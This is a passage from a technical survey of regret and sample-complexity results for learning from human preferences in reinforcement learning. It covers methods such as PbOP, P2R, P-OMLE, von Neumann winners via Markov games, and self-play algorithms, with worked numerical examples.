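Chen, Zhong and colleagues gave the first regret bound for learning from trajectory comparisons with general function classes. Their learner starts with a class of candidate functions $f(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ for the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, and a class of possible transition models. It needs neither a reward function nor a link function. They assume that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that this always holds if the policy may randomize, so the target is a von Neumann winner.

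The algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), has four steps in each round.

1. It fits a preference function to all past labels by least squares and keeps every candidate that stays close to the fit on the pairs compared so far. The largest disagreement among these candidates about a new pair is the pair's bonus.
2. It fits a transition model to the observed transitions, keeps the models close to the fit, and computes a similar bonus for each state and action.
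3. It keeps every policy whose estimated chance of winning, plus the bonuses, is at least one half against every other policy.
4. From these it picks the two policies with the largest total bonus, runs both and obtains one label.

Steps 3 and 4 follow Dueling RL. Step 2 uses *value-targeted regression*, because a learner cannot estimate the probability of every next state when there are too many to list. The learner instead chooses a function $V$ of the next state and looks for a model that predicts the average of $V$ correctly. With numerical rewards, $V$ is the learner's current estimate of the value function, so the model becomes accurate about what matters for planning. PbOP has no such estimate, so for each state and action it uses the function with values between 0 and 1 whose predicted average differs most among the remaining models. For example, if the models' probabilities that a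 question brings a useful description range from 0.6 to 0.8, then the predicted averages of a function equal to 1 for useful descriptions and 0 for vague ones differ by up to 0.2, whereas a constant function has the same average under every model.

The regret adds up, for both policies in each round, the amount by which the target policy's chance of beating them exceeds one half. With high probability it is at most

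$$\widetilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_P H T\log N_P}+\sqrt{d_C T\log N_C}\Big),$$

where $d_P$ and $d_C$ are the eluder dimensions of the transition and comparison classes. The *covering numbers* $N_P$ and $N_C$ count how many functions it takes to approximate every member of each class closely. The number of states does not appear. The proof shows that a round's regret is at most a constant multiple of the bonuses of the chosen pair, and the eluder dimension limits how often those bonuses can be large.

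If preferences are linear in $d_1$ features and transition probabilities are linear in $d_2$ features of the state, action and next state, the bound becomes $d_2\sqrt{HT}+d_1\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. With 50 features of each kind and 10 steps, this is about $208\sqrt T$, so the bound on average regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 4.3 million comparisons. Chen, Zhong and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $(d_1+d_2)\sqrt T$. The two bounds differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt H$, which they conjecture a finer analysis of the algorithm would remove.

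The bound depends on the slope constant $\alpha$ only through the eluder dimension. For a link applied to a linear score, Chen, Zhong and colleagues bound this dimension by $d\,r^2$ up to a logarithm, where $r$ is the largest slope of the link divided by the smallest. For the logistic link, $r^2$ is 1.6 when differences are at most 1, but about 30 million when they can reach 10, which multiplies the second term of the regret by 5,500.

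Like Dueling RL, PbOP is impractical to run because step 3 compares every policy with every other. Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient.

### A measure that covers all model classes

A small eluder dimension is sufficient for efficient learning but not always necessary. Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, use a measure that gives lower bounds as well as upper ones. For a set $\mathcal M$ of possible environments, the *decision-estimation coefficient* describes the best available trade-off between acting well now and learning which environment is the true one. The version for preferences, in the paper's 2024 revision, is

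$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma=\sup_{\mu}\,\inf_{p}\,\sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\mathrm{SubOpt}_M(p)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p,\,M'\sim\mu}\,D^2\big(M(\pi),M'(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the learner's current belief about the environment and $p$ is its random choice of two policies. The first term is how far an opponent could outperform that choice in $M$. The second uses the Hellinger distance $D$ to measure how much the observations under $M$ differ from what the learner expects. The coefficient is small if the learner can always find policies that either perform well or reveal that its belief is wrong.

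The corresponding algorithm has regret of at most

$$T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma+10\,\gamma\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta).$$

If $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is about $d/\gamma$, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT\ln|\mathcal M|}$. The lower bound, $\tfrac{T}{3}\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ with $\gamma$ of order $T$, is then only of order $d$ and does not grow with $T$. The coefficient gives upper and lower bounds on the difficulty of every model class, but for many classes these bounds are far apart.

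### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Wang and colleagues asked whether preference-based learning needs special algorithms. Ailon and colleagues had shown that bandit algorithms for numerical rewards could handle duels. Wang and colleagues' Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) does something similar for MDPs. It sits between the labeller and an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, called the base algorithm, and supplies the numerical rewards that the base algorithm requires.

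P2R's confidence set $\mathcal B$ initially contains every reward function in a given class. P2R also runs a random policy once to obtain a reference trajectory $\tau_0$. Whenever the base algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, P2R proceeds as follows.

1. If it has already scored $\tau$, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise it computes $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$ for every reward function $r$ in $\mathcal B$. If no two of these values differ by $2\varepsilon_0$ or more, it returns any of them and does not involve the labeller.
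3. If they differ by more, the labeller compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. P2R inverts the link at the observed share of wins, which gives an estimate $\hat r$ of the difference in return.
4. It stores $\hat r$ and removes from $\mathcal B$ every reward function whose total squared error on the stored estimates exceeds $\varepsilon_0^2/4$.

Suppose each turn in a three-turn laptop conversation is either a question or a repair, with one unknown reward for every question and another for every repair. The reference conversation has one question and two repairs. Once labellers have compared it with a conversation of two questions and one repair, P2R can score a conversation of three repairs without asking labellers again, because the rewards of these two conversations differ from the reference's by equal amounts in opposite directions.

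Theorem 4 of the paper gives the cost. It assumes that the class contains the true reward function and that the link is known, with a slope of at least $\alpha$. The base algorithm must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $C(\varepsilon,\delta)$ episodes, even if each reward it receives is wrong by up to $g(\varepsilon)$. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the base algorithm and P2R together find such a policy using

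$$C(\varepsilon,\delta)\ \text{episodes}\quad\text{and}\quad\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g(\varepsilon)^2}\right)\text{comparisons},$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class after one allows an arbitrary constant to be added to each function. The number of episodes is the same as with numerical rewards. At most $d$ trajectories can surprise P2R enough to require labels. Each of them takes about $d/(\alpha g(\varepsilon))^2$ comparisons, because the errors in up to $d$ stored estimates add up when P2R decides which reward functions to remove.

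In P2R, the base algorithm explores, and labellers judge only what it finds. Wang and colleagues compare this with two simpler approaches. Asking for labels on every trajectory would make the labellers' work grow with the number of episodes, and training would have to pause at each episode to wait for an answer. Learning the complete reward function first would require data from every relevant part of the environment, which is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

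For a tabular MDP with the base algorithm UCBVI-BF, the theorem gives

$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ episodes and }\ \widetilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ comparisons}.$$

With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, a tenth of the maximum return, the first formula gives 50,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The labellers compare single steps, whose rewards differ by at most 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.197 for the logistic link and the second formula gives about 6.5 million comparisons, or 130 per episode. Much of this count comes from the theorem's generality. In a table, an error about one state-action pair does not affect the others. Estimating each of the 50 rewards separately to within $\varepsilon/H=0.1$ takes about 2,600 comparisons each by the usual sampling bound, or 130,000 in all.

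Large state spaces require a different base algorithm, GOLF, which assumes realizability and completeness for a class $\mathcal F$ of value functions. Its measure of difficulty is the Bellman-eluder dimension $d_{BE}$, which applies the idea of counting surprises to errors in the Bellman equation. P2R with GOLF needs about $d_{BE}H^4\ln|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $d_{BE}\,d^2H^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. P2R could use an existing algorithm for numerical rewards, whereas the first proof for general function classes had required a new one.

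### P-OMLE

An interface that treats the base algorithm as a black box can use more labels than necessary. For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), and the number of comparisons grows like $d^3/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ if the reward class has the same dimension $d$ with and without added constants. They therefore also modify OMLE to create P-OMLE, which keeps every pair of reward function and transition model that fits the data almost as well as the best pair.

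1. Among all policies and all remaining combinations, it finds the one with the highest predicted return relative to the reference trajectory.
2. It runs this policy and obtains a single label comparing the new trajectory with the reference.
3. It runs the policy again, or in some problems a set of related policies, to learn about the transitions.
4. It discards the reward functions and transition models that the new data make too unlikely.

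P-OMLE uses each label directly and never needs to repeat a comparison until it has an accurate estimate. When one exploration policy per round is enough, the bound on both episodes and comparisons is

$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2d_P\ln|\mathcal P|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^2d\,\ln|\mathcal R|}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal R$ are the classes of transition models and reward functions, and $d_P$ measures the difficulty of learning the transitions.

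Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement from cubic to linear dependence on $d$. However, for a linear reward class, $\ln|\mathcal R|$ also grows like $d$, so the bounds to compare are $d^3$ and $H^2d^2$. With $d=50$ and $H=10$, these are 125,000 and 250,000, before multiplying by the common factor of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)^2$. By these bounds, P-OMLE saves labels only when $d$ exceeds $H^2$. It also requires a label in every round, so it needs more labels when the transitions are hard to learn.

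Both papers also consider labellers who judge several trajectories at once. Chen, Zhong and colleagues run $n$ policies per round and collect a label for every pair. For a fixed total number of trajectories, raising $n$ from 2 to 10 reduces the preference term of the regret by a factor of 2.2 but multiplies the number of labels by nine. Wang and colleagues have the labeller rank $K$ trajectories, which yields $K/2$ independent comparisons under the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. To exploit this, P2R would put several copies of the same two trajectories into one ranking. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would judge each copy afresh, and suggest that the saving may be an artefact of the model.

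### Whether comparisons are harder than rewards

From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF "may not be more difficult than standard RL". Learning from comparisons can hardly be easier, either. Chen, Zhong and colleagues show that a learner who receives one success-or-failure label per episode can simulate a labeller who compares trajectories. The learner runs two policies, prefers the success to the failure, and tosses a coin if the labels agree. If the two trajectories succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the first wins with probability $(1+0.8-0.5)/2=0.65$. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons can therefore also learn from success labels, and the paper uses this reduction to obtain its lower bound.

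The claim in the other direction depends on what the labellers compare. The tabular and GOLF results both use comparisons of single state-action pairs, where the labeller has to judge only the immediate reward. In the laptop conversation, a question has zero immediate reward, and a labeller would have to ignore its benefit in later turns, even though that benefit is the reason for asking. If labellers can judge immediate rewards reliably, the learner has a reward estimate for every step, so it is unsurprising that it needs no more episodes than usual.

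When labellers compare whole trajectories, P2R can return only one number per trajectory, its total reward. Wang and colleagues note that the base algorithm must then be able to learn from totals, which UCBVI-BF and GOLF cannot do. UCBVI-TS, developed by Efroni and colleagues, can learn from totals, but its regret bound guarantees an average shortfall of 1 only after 1.25 billion episodes in the running example, compared with 50,000 for UCBVI-BF. P2R adds no episodes to either figure. The increase comes from replacing per-step rewards with a total, and Theorem 4 does not include it because the theorem is stated for a given base algorithm.

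Chen, Mei and Bai's later analysis supports the same reading. They fix an opponent, let the learner run a policy against it, and give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the learner can solve this problem efficiently for every known opponent, it can also learn efficiently from preferences. Learning from preferences is therefore not much harder than solving a set of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. But each of those problems has a single binary reward for the whole trajectory, and Chen, Jia and colleagues proved in 2025 that in some environments, learning from such outcome rewards takes exponentially more episodes than learning from rewards at each step.

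The number of comparisons also depends on how much reward error the base algorithm tolerates. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm that needs $C$ episodes tolerate reward errors of up to $1/C$. Substituting this into Theorem 4 gives $d^2C^2/\alpha^2$ comparisons, which grows with the square of the number of episodes. For $C=50{,}000$ and $d=50$, the numerator alone is about 6 trillion. P2R therefore saves human effort only with base algorithms that tolerate much larger errors, such as the tabular methods for which the paper proves a tolerance of $\varepsilon/(4H)$.

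The number of comparisons also depends on the complexity of the reward class for whole trajectories. If returns are linear in 50 known features, $d$ is about 50. If a labeller may assign arbitrary values to action sequences, $d$ can be as large as the number of sequences, as in the example with one success among $2^{50}$. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can also increase the dimension. It adds one dimension for a linear class, but for a general class the paper's upper bound rises from $d$ to the order of $Hd^{3/2}/\varepsilon_0$. With $d=50$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, that is about 35,000, and Theorem 4 squares it. The true increase may be much smaller than this bound.

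The largest factor is $\alpha$. For the logistic link, comparing whole 10-step trajectories instead of single steps raises $1/\alpha^2$ from 26 to 490 million. In 2023, the case that preference-based learning is as difficult as ordinary reinforcement learning was strong when labellers judged single steps. For whole trajectories, it depended on a simple reward class, a narrow range of returns and a base algorithm that learns well from total rewards.

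For bandits, the dependence on $\alpha$ has since become much weaker. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, study general reward classes with the logistic link. They cite a proof that the usual eluder dimension must grow with $1/\alpha$, and replace it with a version that accounts for the slope at the reward differences between the compared options. Their algorithm picks the pair of options that maximizes the sum of their estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about the difference between them. As its estimates improve, both options are close to the best one, so the learner mostly compares near-equals, where the logistic curve is steepest. As a result, $1/\alpha$ appears only in a lower-order term of the regret bound, and they conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct rewards.

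This argument does not extend easily to trajectories. Two near-best options in a bandit have nearly the same value, but two runs of the same excellent policy in an MDP can have very different returns if the transitions are random. A learner that has found the best policy may therefore still be comparing trajectories on the flat part of the curve.

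## 2022–2026: preferences that no single reward function explains

The slope constant $\alpha$ is meaningful only if the labels come from a reward function. With an increasing link, a trajectory that wins more than half of its comparisons with another must have the higher return. Returns are numbers, so these wins can never form a cycle, but human preferences sometimes do. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by Amos Tversky in which people's preferences were intransitive, and the example of the chatbot's three replies showed that a group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's are consistent.

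In the second half of their paper, Wang and colleagues therefore give up both the reward function and the link. They assume only that the labeller prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with some fixed probability $M(\tau,\tau')$, where $M(\tau',\tau)=1-M(\tau,\tau')$. One policy then beats another with probability

$$U(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\pi'}\big[M(\tau,\tau')\big].$$

Without a single reward function to maximize, "the best policy" no longer has its usual meaning, so the target is a von Neumann winner, a randomized policy $\pi^\star$ with $U(\pi^\star,\pi)\ge\tfrac12$ for every $\pi$. Social choice theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. According to Wang and colleagues, it is the only solution that satisfies two consistency properties from social choice theory, one about merging groups of voters and the other about adding similar options.

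### A cycle among policies

Wang and colleagues mention a kitchen-cleaning robot that people judge by the final state of the kitchen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has time to finish only one of the floor, the dishes and the counters, and that the judges' rankings form the same cycle as the chatbot users' rankings. A clean floor beats clean dishes with probability 0.8, dishes beat counters with probability 0.6, and counters beat the floor with probability 0.6.

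The robot chooses a policy, which only partly determines the result. Starting with the floor always yields a clean floor. Starting at the sink yields clean dishes or clean counters with equal probability. Starting with the counters yields clean counters 90 per cent of the time and clean dishes otherwise. The table gives the probability that each row's policy beats each column's.

| Policy | Floor first | Sink first | Counters first | Von Neumann weight |
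|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor first | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| Sink first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| Counters first | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The policies form a cycle too, and the von Neumann winner draws one of them at random before each episode. But the von Neumann winner depends on the transitions as well as on the judges. If starting with the counters worked only 70 per cent of the time, floor first would beat it with probability 0.52. Floor first would then beat both rivals, and the von Neumann winner would always choose it, even though the judges' preferences were unchanged. A learner therefore has to explore the environment to find the von Neumann winner, just as it does to find the policy with the highest return.

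### Two copies of one environment

A *Markov game* is an MDP with several players, each of whom chooses actions. Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a Markov game by giving each of two players a copy of the original MDP. Each player's actions affect only that player's copy, so the copies are connected only through the payoff. At the end, the first player receives $M(\tau,\tau')$ and the second receives $1-M(\tau,\tau')$.

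Each player may base its actions only on what happened in its own copy of the MDP, so its possible strategies are exactly the policies of the original MDP. Without this restriction, a robot that saw its rival cleaning the counters could switch to washing the dishes, because clean dishes are preferred to clean counters. No policy for a single kitchen can respond to a rival in this way.

Suppose the pair $(\mu,\nu)$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The second player could copy $\mu$ and win half the time, so the first player's payoff is at most $\tfrac12$. The first player could likewise copy $\nu$, so the payoff is also at least $\tfrac12$. Since the second player cannot do better than $\nu$, $\mu$ wins at least half its comparisons against every policy. This makes $\mu$ a von Neumann winner, and the same reasoning applies to $\nu$.

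The reduction is short but does not make the problem easy. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* that standard algorithms for Markov games assume both players see a common state, so they do not directly find an equilibrium among policies that each see only one copy.

### Judging by the final state

The game becomes tractable if the labeller looks only at the two final states, as in the kitchen. Fix the second player's policy, and let $\mu'(s')$ be the probability that it ends in state $s'$. If the first player ends in state $s$, its expected payoff is

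$$u(s)=\sum_{s'}\mu'(s')\,M(s,s').$$

This is an ordinary reward for reaching $s$. Against a rival that starts with the floor, the reward is 0.5 for a clean floor, 0.2 for clean dishes and 0.6 for clean counters. Against one that starts at the sink, the rewards are 0.6 for the floor, 0.55 for the dishes and 0.45 for the counters, so the best result is now a clean floor instead of clean counters.

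The rival is learning too, so the rewards change from one episode to the next. Theorists already had algorithms for this problem, known as an *adversarial MDP*, in which the transition probabilities stay the same but an adversary may choose new rewards for every episode. Wang and colleagues run two copies of such an algorithm against each other.

1. Each copy chooses a policy and runs it for one episode.
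2. The labeller compares the two final states and gives a label $y$, equal to 1 if the first is better.
3. The first copy receives $y$ as the reward for its last action, and the second receives $1-y$. All earlier rewards are zero.
4. After $T$ rounds, the output is one of the first copy's policies, drawn at random at the start of each episode.

Their Theorem 12 shows that this works. Suppose that each copy's regret against the best fixed policy is at most $B_T$. Then

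$$\sum_t U(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)\ge\max_\pi\sum_t U(\pi,\pi_t^2)-B_T,$$

$$\sum_t\big(1-U(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)\big)\ge\max_\pi\sum_t\big(1-U(\pi_t^1,\pi)\big)-B_T.$$

Write $\bar\pi^1$ and $\bar\pi^2$ for the random mixtures of the two copies' policies. Adding the inequalities and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\max_\pi U(\pi,\bar\pi^2)-\min_\pi U(\bar\pi^1,\pi)\le\frac{2B_T}{T}.$$

The first term is at least $\tfrac12$, because $\pi$ could be $\bar\pi^2$ itself. So no policy beats $\bar\pi^1$ with probability above $\tfrac12+2B_T/T$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, this bound approaches $\tfrac12$.

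The guarantees for adversarial MDPs usually compare the learner with the best *Markov* policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state. This is as strong as comparing with the best policy that uses memory, because the payoff depends only on the final state, and for every policy with memory, some Markov policy reaches the final states with the same probabilities.

Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by the *duality gap*, which is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. For a tabular MDP, a known algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^3T}$ brings the gap down to $\varepsilon$ after about

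$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, with one comparison in each. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 50 million. The adversarial algorithm allows for a reward at every step, whereas the reduction pays only at the last, so the true number may be much smaller. The computation is fast, and the bound does not contain $\alpha$, because the learner aims at win rates and never has to convert them into returns.

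For linear MDPs, the same reduction gives a bound of $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$ rounds. With $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^{28}$, so the result shows only that a polynomial number of rounds is enough. The exponents come from the adversarial algorithm that Wang and colleagues used, whose regret grows like $T^{6/7}$. An algorithm with lower regret would immediately improve the bound.

The output may be a mixture of millions of policies. In a tabular MDP, the learner can replace it with a single Markov policy by running the mixture for more episodes and copying how often it takes each action in each state. The lemma as printed gives about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ further episodes, but its proof requires $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, or 500,000 in the example.

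### Judging the whole trajectory

If the labeller cares about what happened along the way, the payoff against a fixed rival is a function $u(\tau)$ of the whole trajectory. The best next action may then depend on the history, as with the non-Markovian rewards in Dueling RL, and a Bellman equation over the current state alone no longer applies.

In principle, including the history in the state always reduces the problem to the previous case, because the final state then contains the whole trajectory. But in the example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are about $10^{17}$ trajectories, and the bound grows with the square of the number of states. A chatbot's state already contains the whole dialogue, so comparisons of entire conversations meet the condition for Theorem 12, but the theorem is of little use there because hardly any state recurs.

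For general trajectory preferences, Wang and colleagues again adapt OMLE, the method behind P-OMLE. The learner now keeps pairs of a preference function and a transition model, and it plans for two players.

1. It looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate, using whichever remaining combination is most favourable to that policy.
2. It looks for the opponent that does best against this policy, now using the combination most favourable to the opponent.
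3. It runs both, obtains a label, and then explores and discards poorly fitting combinations as P-OMLE does.

When one exploration policy is enough, this takes about

$$\frac{d_P\ln|\mathcal P|+d_M\ln|\mathcal M|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal M$ are the classes of transition models and preference functions, $d_P$ measures the difficulty of learning the transitions and $d_M$ is the eluder dimension of $\mathcal M$. The result also covers some environments in which the learner sees only part of the state.

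Theorem 13, which states this guarantee, bounds the amount of data but not the computing time. The first step searches over all policies, all opponents and all remaining models at once, which is impractical for the same reason as the search in Dueling RL. The amount of data can also be large, because $d_M$ can be as large as the number of trajectory pairs if $\mathcal M$ permits an arbitrary probability for every pair. Wang and colleagues left open whether the search for a von Neumann winner reduces to an ordinary single-player problem, which would allow faster methods.

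### Self-play in conversations

Because the game is symmetric, a learner can play both sides with one policy. Later work developed this *self-play* for conversations. The results bound the number of policy updates but not the number of episodes or human labels, because they assume that the learner can calculate the win rates exactly.

Wu and colleagues summarize two such methods from 2024, both of which compare final states. Swamy and colleagues proved that about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ updates suffice for their method, while the method of Shani and colleagues needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates.

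Wu and colleagues themselves place a comparison at every step. After turn $h$, the labeller compares the two conversations so far, and a player's payoff is the sum of its win probabilities over all $H$ turns. Their first algorithm, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), changes the policy by the rule

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q_t(s,a)},$$

where $\beta$ is a step size and $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected number of comparisons that a player will win from this turn on if it gives answer $a$ and then follows the current policy against a copy of itself. With $\beta=0.5$, an answer that wins 0.4 comparisons more than another gains 22 per cent on it in a single update. MPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ updates.

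The second algorithm, Optimistic MPO (OMPO), extrapolates payoffs to anticipate its opponent. If an answer's payoff has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 since the last update, OMPO uses 0.7 for the next one. It also updates the probabilities of visiting each state and taking each action there, rather than the policy itself, which ensures that each player uses only its own conversation. OMPO reduces the number of updates needed to about $H/\varepsilon$.

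A sum of payoffs over $H$ turns can reach $H$, so the payoffs must be put on the same scale before these rates can be compared with the earlier ones. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $H\varepsilon$ gives $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ for MPO, the same as for Swamy and colleagues, and $1/\varepsilon$ for OMPO. The OMPO rate leaves out a factor that is logarithmic in the smallest probability with which the initial policy reaches any state and action. In a dialogue that probability is a product over all the turns so far, so its logarithm grows roughly like $H$. OMPO's rate is still better with this factor included. On ten small random gridworlds, where exact calculation is possible, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, whereas MPO needed 2,000.

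Scoring every turn also changes the goal. Suppose that opening with a question wins the comparison after the first turn with probability 0.2, after the second with 0.4 and after the third with 0.8. These add up to 1.4, less than the 1.5 of an even match. A chatbot trained on this sum would guess a repair instead of asking, although people who read the complete conversations prefer the question four times out of five. Wu and colleagues defend the extra weight on early turns by noting that people master simpler tasks before harder ones. This analogy suits a mathematical argument built up step by step better than a dialogue in which the early turns gather information.

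In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter language model, three rounds of OMPO raised the average score on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations from 6.22 to 6.78 out of 10. A method that compared only whole conversations reached 6.58. But to save computation, the practical versions of MPO and OMPO estimate $Q_t$ from the current turn alone, and another model supplies the preferences. The scores are therefore weak evidence about planning over several turns, which is the subject of the theorems.

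### A pair of options at every state

The methods described so far run two separate episodes and compare them. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, instead study a protocol in which a single episode contains a duel at every state. For example, an online shop shows a visitor two products, records which one the visitor clicks, and then shows two more. The pair shown affects what the visitor wants to see next.

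At each state the learner chooses an ordered pair from $K$ arms and sees which arm wins. The process then moves to a next state whose distribution may depend on the pair. The preference probabilities can be cyclic and can change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as an adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. The transition probabilities stay the same, so the model does not fit a shop where visitors' tastes change over time and the next page depends on which product the visitor clicked.

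The loss of each duel is 1 minus the average Borda score of the two arms. An arm's Borda score is its chance of beating a uniformly random arm in the same state. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Tsuchiya and colleagues chose the Borda score because it exists for any preferences and is linear in the win probabilities, which makes it easy to estimate. However, it is still sensitive to near-copies of an option.

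If the learner shows a uniformly random pair, one label gives an unbiased estimate for every arm. The learner records a loss of $K$ for the left-hand arm if that arm loses, and 0 in every other case. A given arm is on the left with probability $1/K$, so its average recorded loss is 1 minus its Borda score. But a good policy rarely shows random pairs, so the learner has to sacrifice some performance to get this information. The first of the paper's two algorithms, for known transition probabilities, collects it as follows.

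1. It chooses the probability $q(s,a)$ of visiting each state $s$ and showing each pair $a$ there. It minimizes the total estimated loss so far, with an entropy term that prevents an early commitment, and reserves at least a fraction $\rho$ of the visits to every state for uniformly random pairs.
2. It runs the corresponding policy and marks the visits on which it showed a random pair.
3. It estimates the Borda scores from the marked visits alone, dividing each record by $\rho\,q(s)$, the probability of obtaining one in state $s$.

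Division by a small $q(s)$ makes the estimates for rarely visited states very noisy. But the learner seldom incurs losses in such states, and in the proof the two effects cancel. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the regret is at most

$$\frac{H\ln(SK^2)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta SKT}{2\rho}+\rho H^2T.$$

The last term is the price of the random pairs. The learner shows about $\rho H$ of them per episode, and each can cost up to $H$ because it may lead the rest of the episode astray. Choosing $\eta$ and $\rho$ to balance the three terms gives regret of order

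$$(H^3SK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. If the pairs do not affect the transitions, a random pair costs only its own loss, the last term falls to $\rho HT$, and the result is $(H^2SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order in both cases, so consequences for later states really do increase the regret by a factor of $H^{1/3}$.

The lower bound for the harder case uses an environment where the informative comparisons are also the damaging ones. Each episode enters one of several parallel chains of states at random. In the first half of a chain, the arms in every state are split into a good group and a bad group. Good arms beat bad arms with probability 0.9, and two arms from the same group are equally likely to win. In some states, one good arm is special and beats the bad arms with probability $0.9+2\Delta$. Comparisons within the good group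 cannot reveal it, so the learner has to include a bad arm in a comparison. Doing so moves the learner to penalty states for the rest of the episode, where its loss at every step in the second half of the chain is at least 0.2 higher than under the best policy.

In each state, finding the special arm among about $K/2$ candidates takes about $K/\Delta^2$ comparisons with bad arms. Each adds regret proportional to $H$, for a total of about $HK/\Delta^2$. Ignoring the special arm adds regret of about $\Delta$ on each of the $T'$ visits to that part of the chain. The worst-case gap $\Delta$ makes these two totals equal, so $\Delta$ is about $(HK/T')^{1/3}$ and the regret is about $(HK)^{1/3}(T')^{2/3}$ per state. There are about $S/H$ chains, so $T'$ is about $TH/S$, and summing over the states gives $(H^3SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Without the penalty states, each comparison with a bad arm would add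 only constant regret, and the extra factor of $H^{1/3}$ would disappear.

With 10 steps, 5 arms and 100 states, counting a state separately at each step, the regret is about $79\,T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average regret per episode falls to 1, a tenth of the largest possible loss, after 500,000 episodes. If the pairs had no effect on the transitions, 50,000 episodes would be enough. In either case, a further tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as many episodes. Regret of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$ is already unavoidable in bandits with changing preferences and Borda scores.

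The first algorithm solves an optimization problem over all states in every episode. The second updates each state separately with a simple formula and runs faster, but its regret bound in the example is $500\,T^{2/3}$, about six times as large. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the first algorithm's bound has two more terms, $HSK\sqrt T$ and $HS^4K^2$. They grow more slowly with $T$, but the $HS^4K^2$ term is 25 billion in the example and remains the largest until $T$ reaches about 5.6 trillion.

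In this model the learner receives $H$ labels per episode and knows which state each one belongs to. The extra factor of $H^{1/3}$ therefore comes from actions affecting later states, not from having only one label for a whole trajectory. Tsuchiya and colleagues note that neither kind of feedback reduces directly to the other. They leave time-varying preferences between trajectories and von Neumann winners for state-by-state duels to future work.

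### Rewards that depend on something hidden

Preferences can be free of cycles and still not fit any reward function defined on visible states and actions. For example, a user who has already answered four questions may resent a fifth, even if it is a good one. According to Zolnouri and Cayci's *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), Kausik and colleagues (2024) modelled such cases with an internal reward state hidden from the learner. The learner observes the environment's state, but the feedback also depends on the internal state, which in this example could be the user's remaining patience.

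Zolnouri and Cayci consider the case where the state of the environment is hidden. Suppose a laptop has either a flat battery or a broken screen, and advice to charge it is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Two users both write "the screen is black". One said earlier that the laptop had been unplugged all week, so the probability of a flat battery is 0.9, whereas for the other it is 0.3. These probabilities are also the expected rewards of the advice in the two conversations. A reward function that depends only on the latest message must assign the same reward in both, however many labels the learner collects.

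The remedy is to make the reward depend on the learner's *belief* $b_t(s)$, the probability of each hidden state $s$ given everything observed so far. The expected reward is then $\sum_s b_t(s)\,r(s,a)$. After action $a_t$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates the belief to

$$b_{t+1}(s')\;\propto\;\Phi(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s),$$

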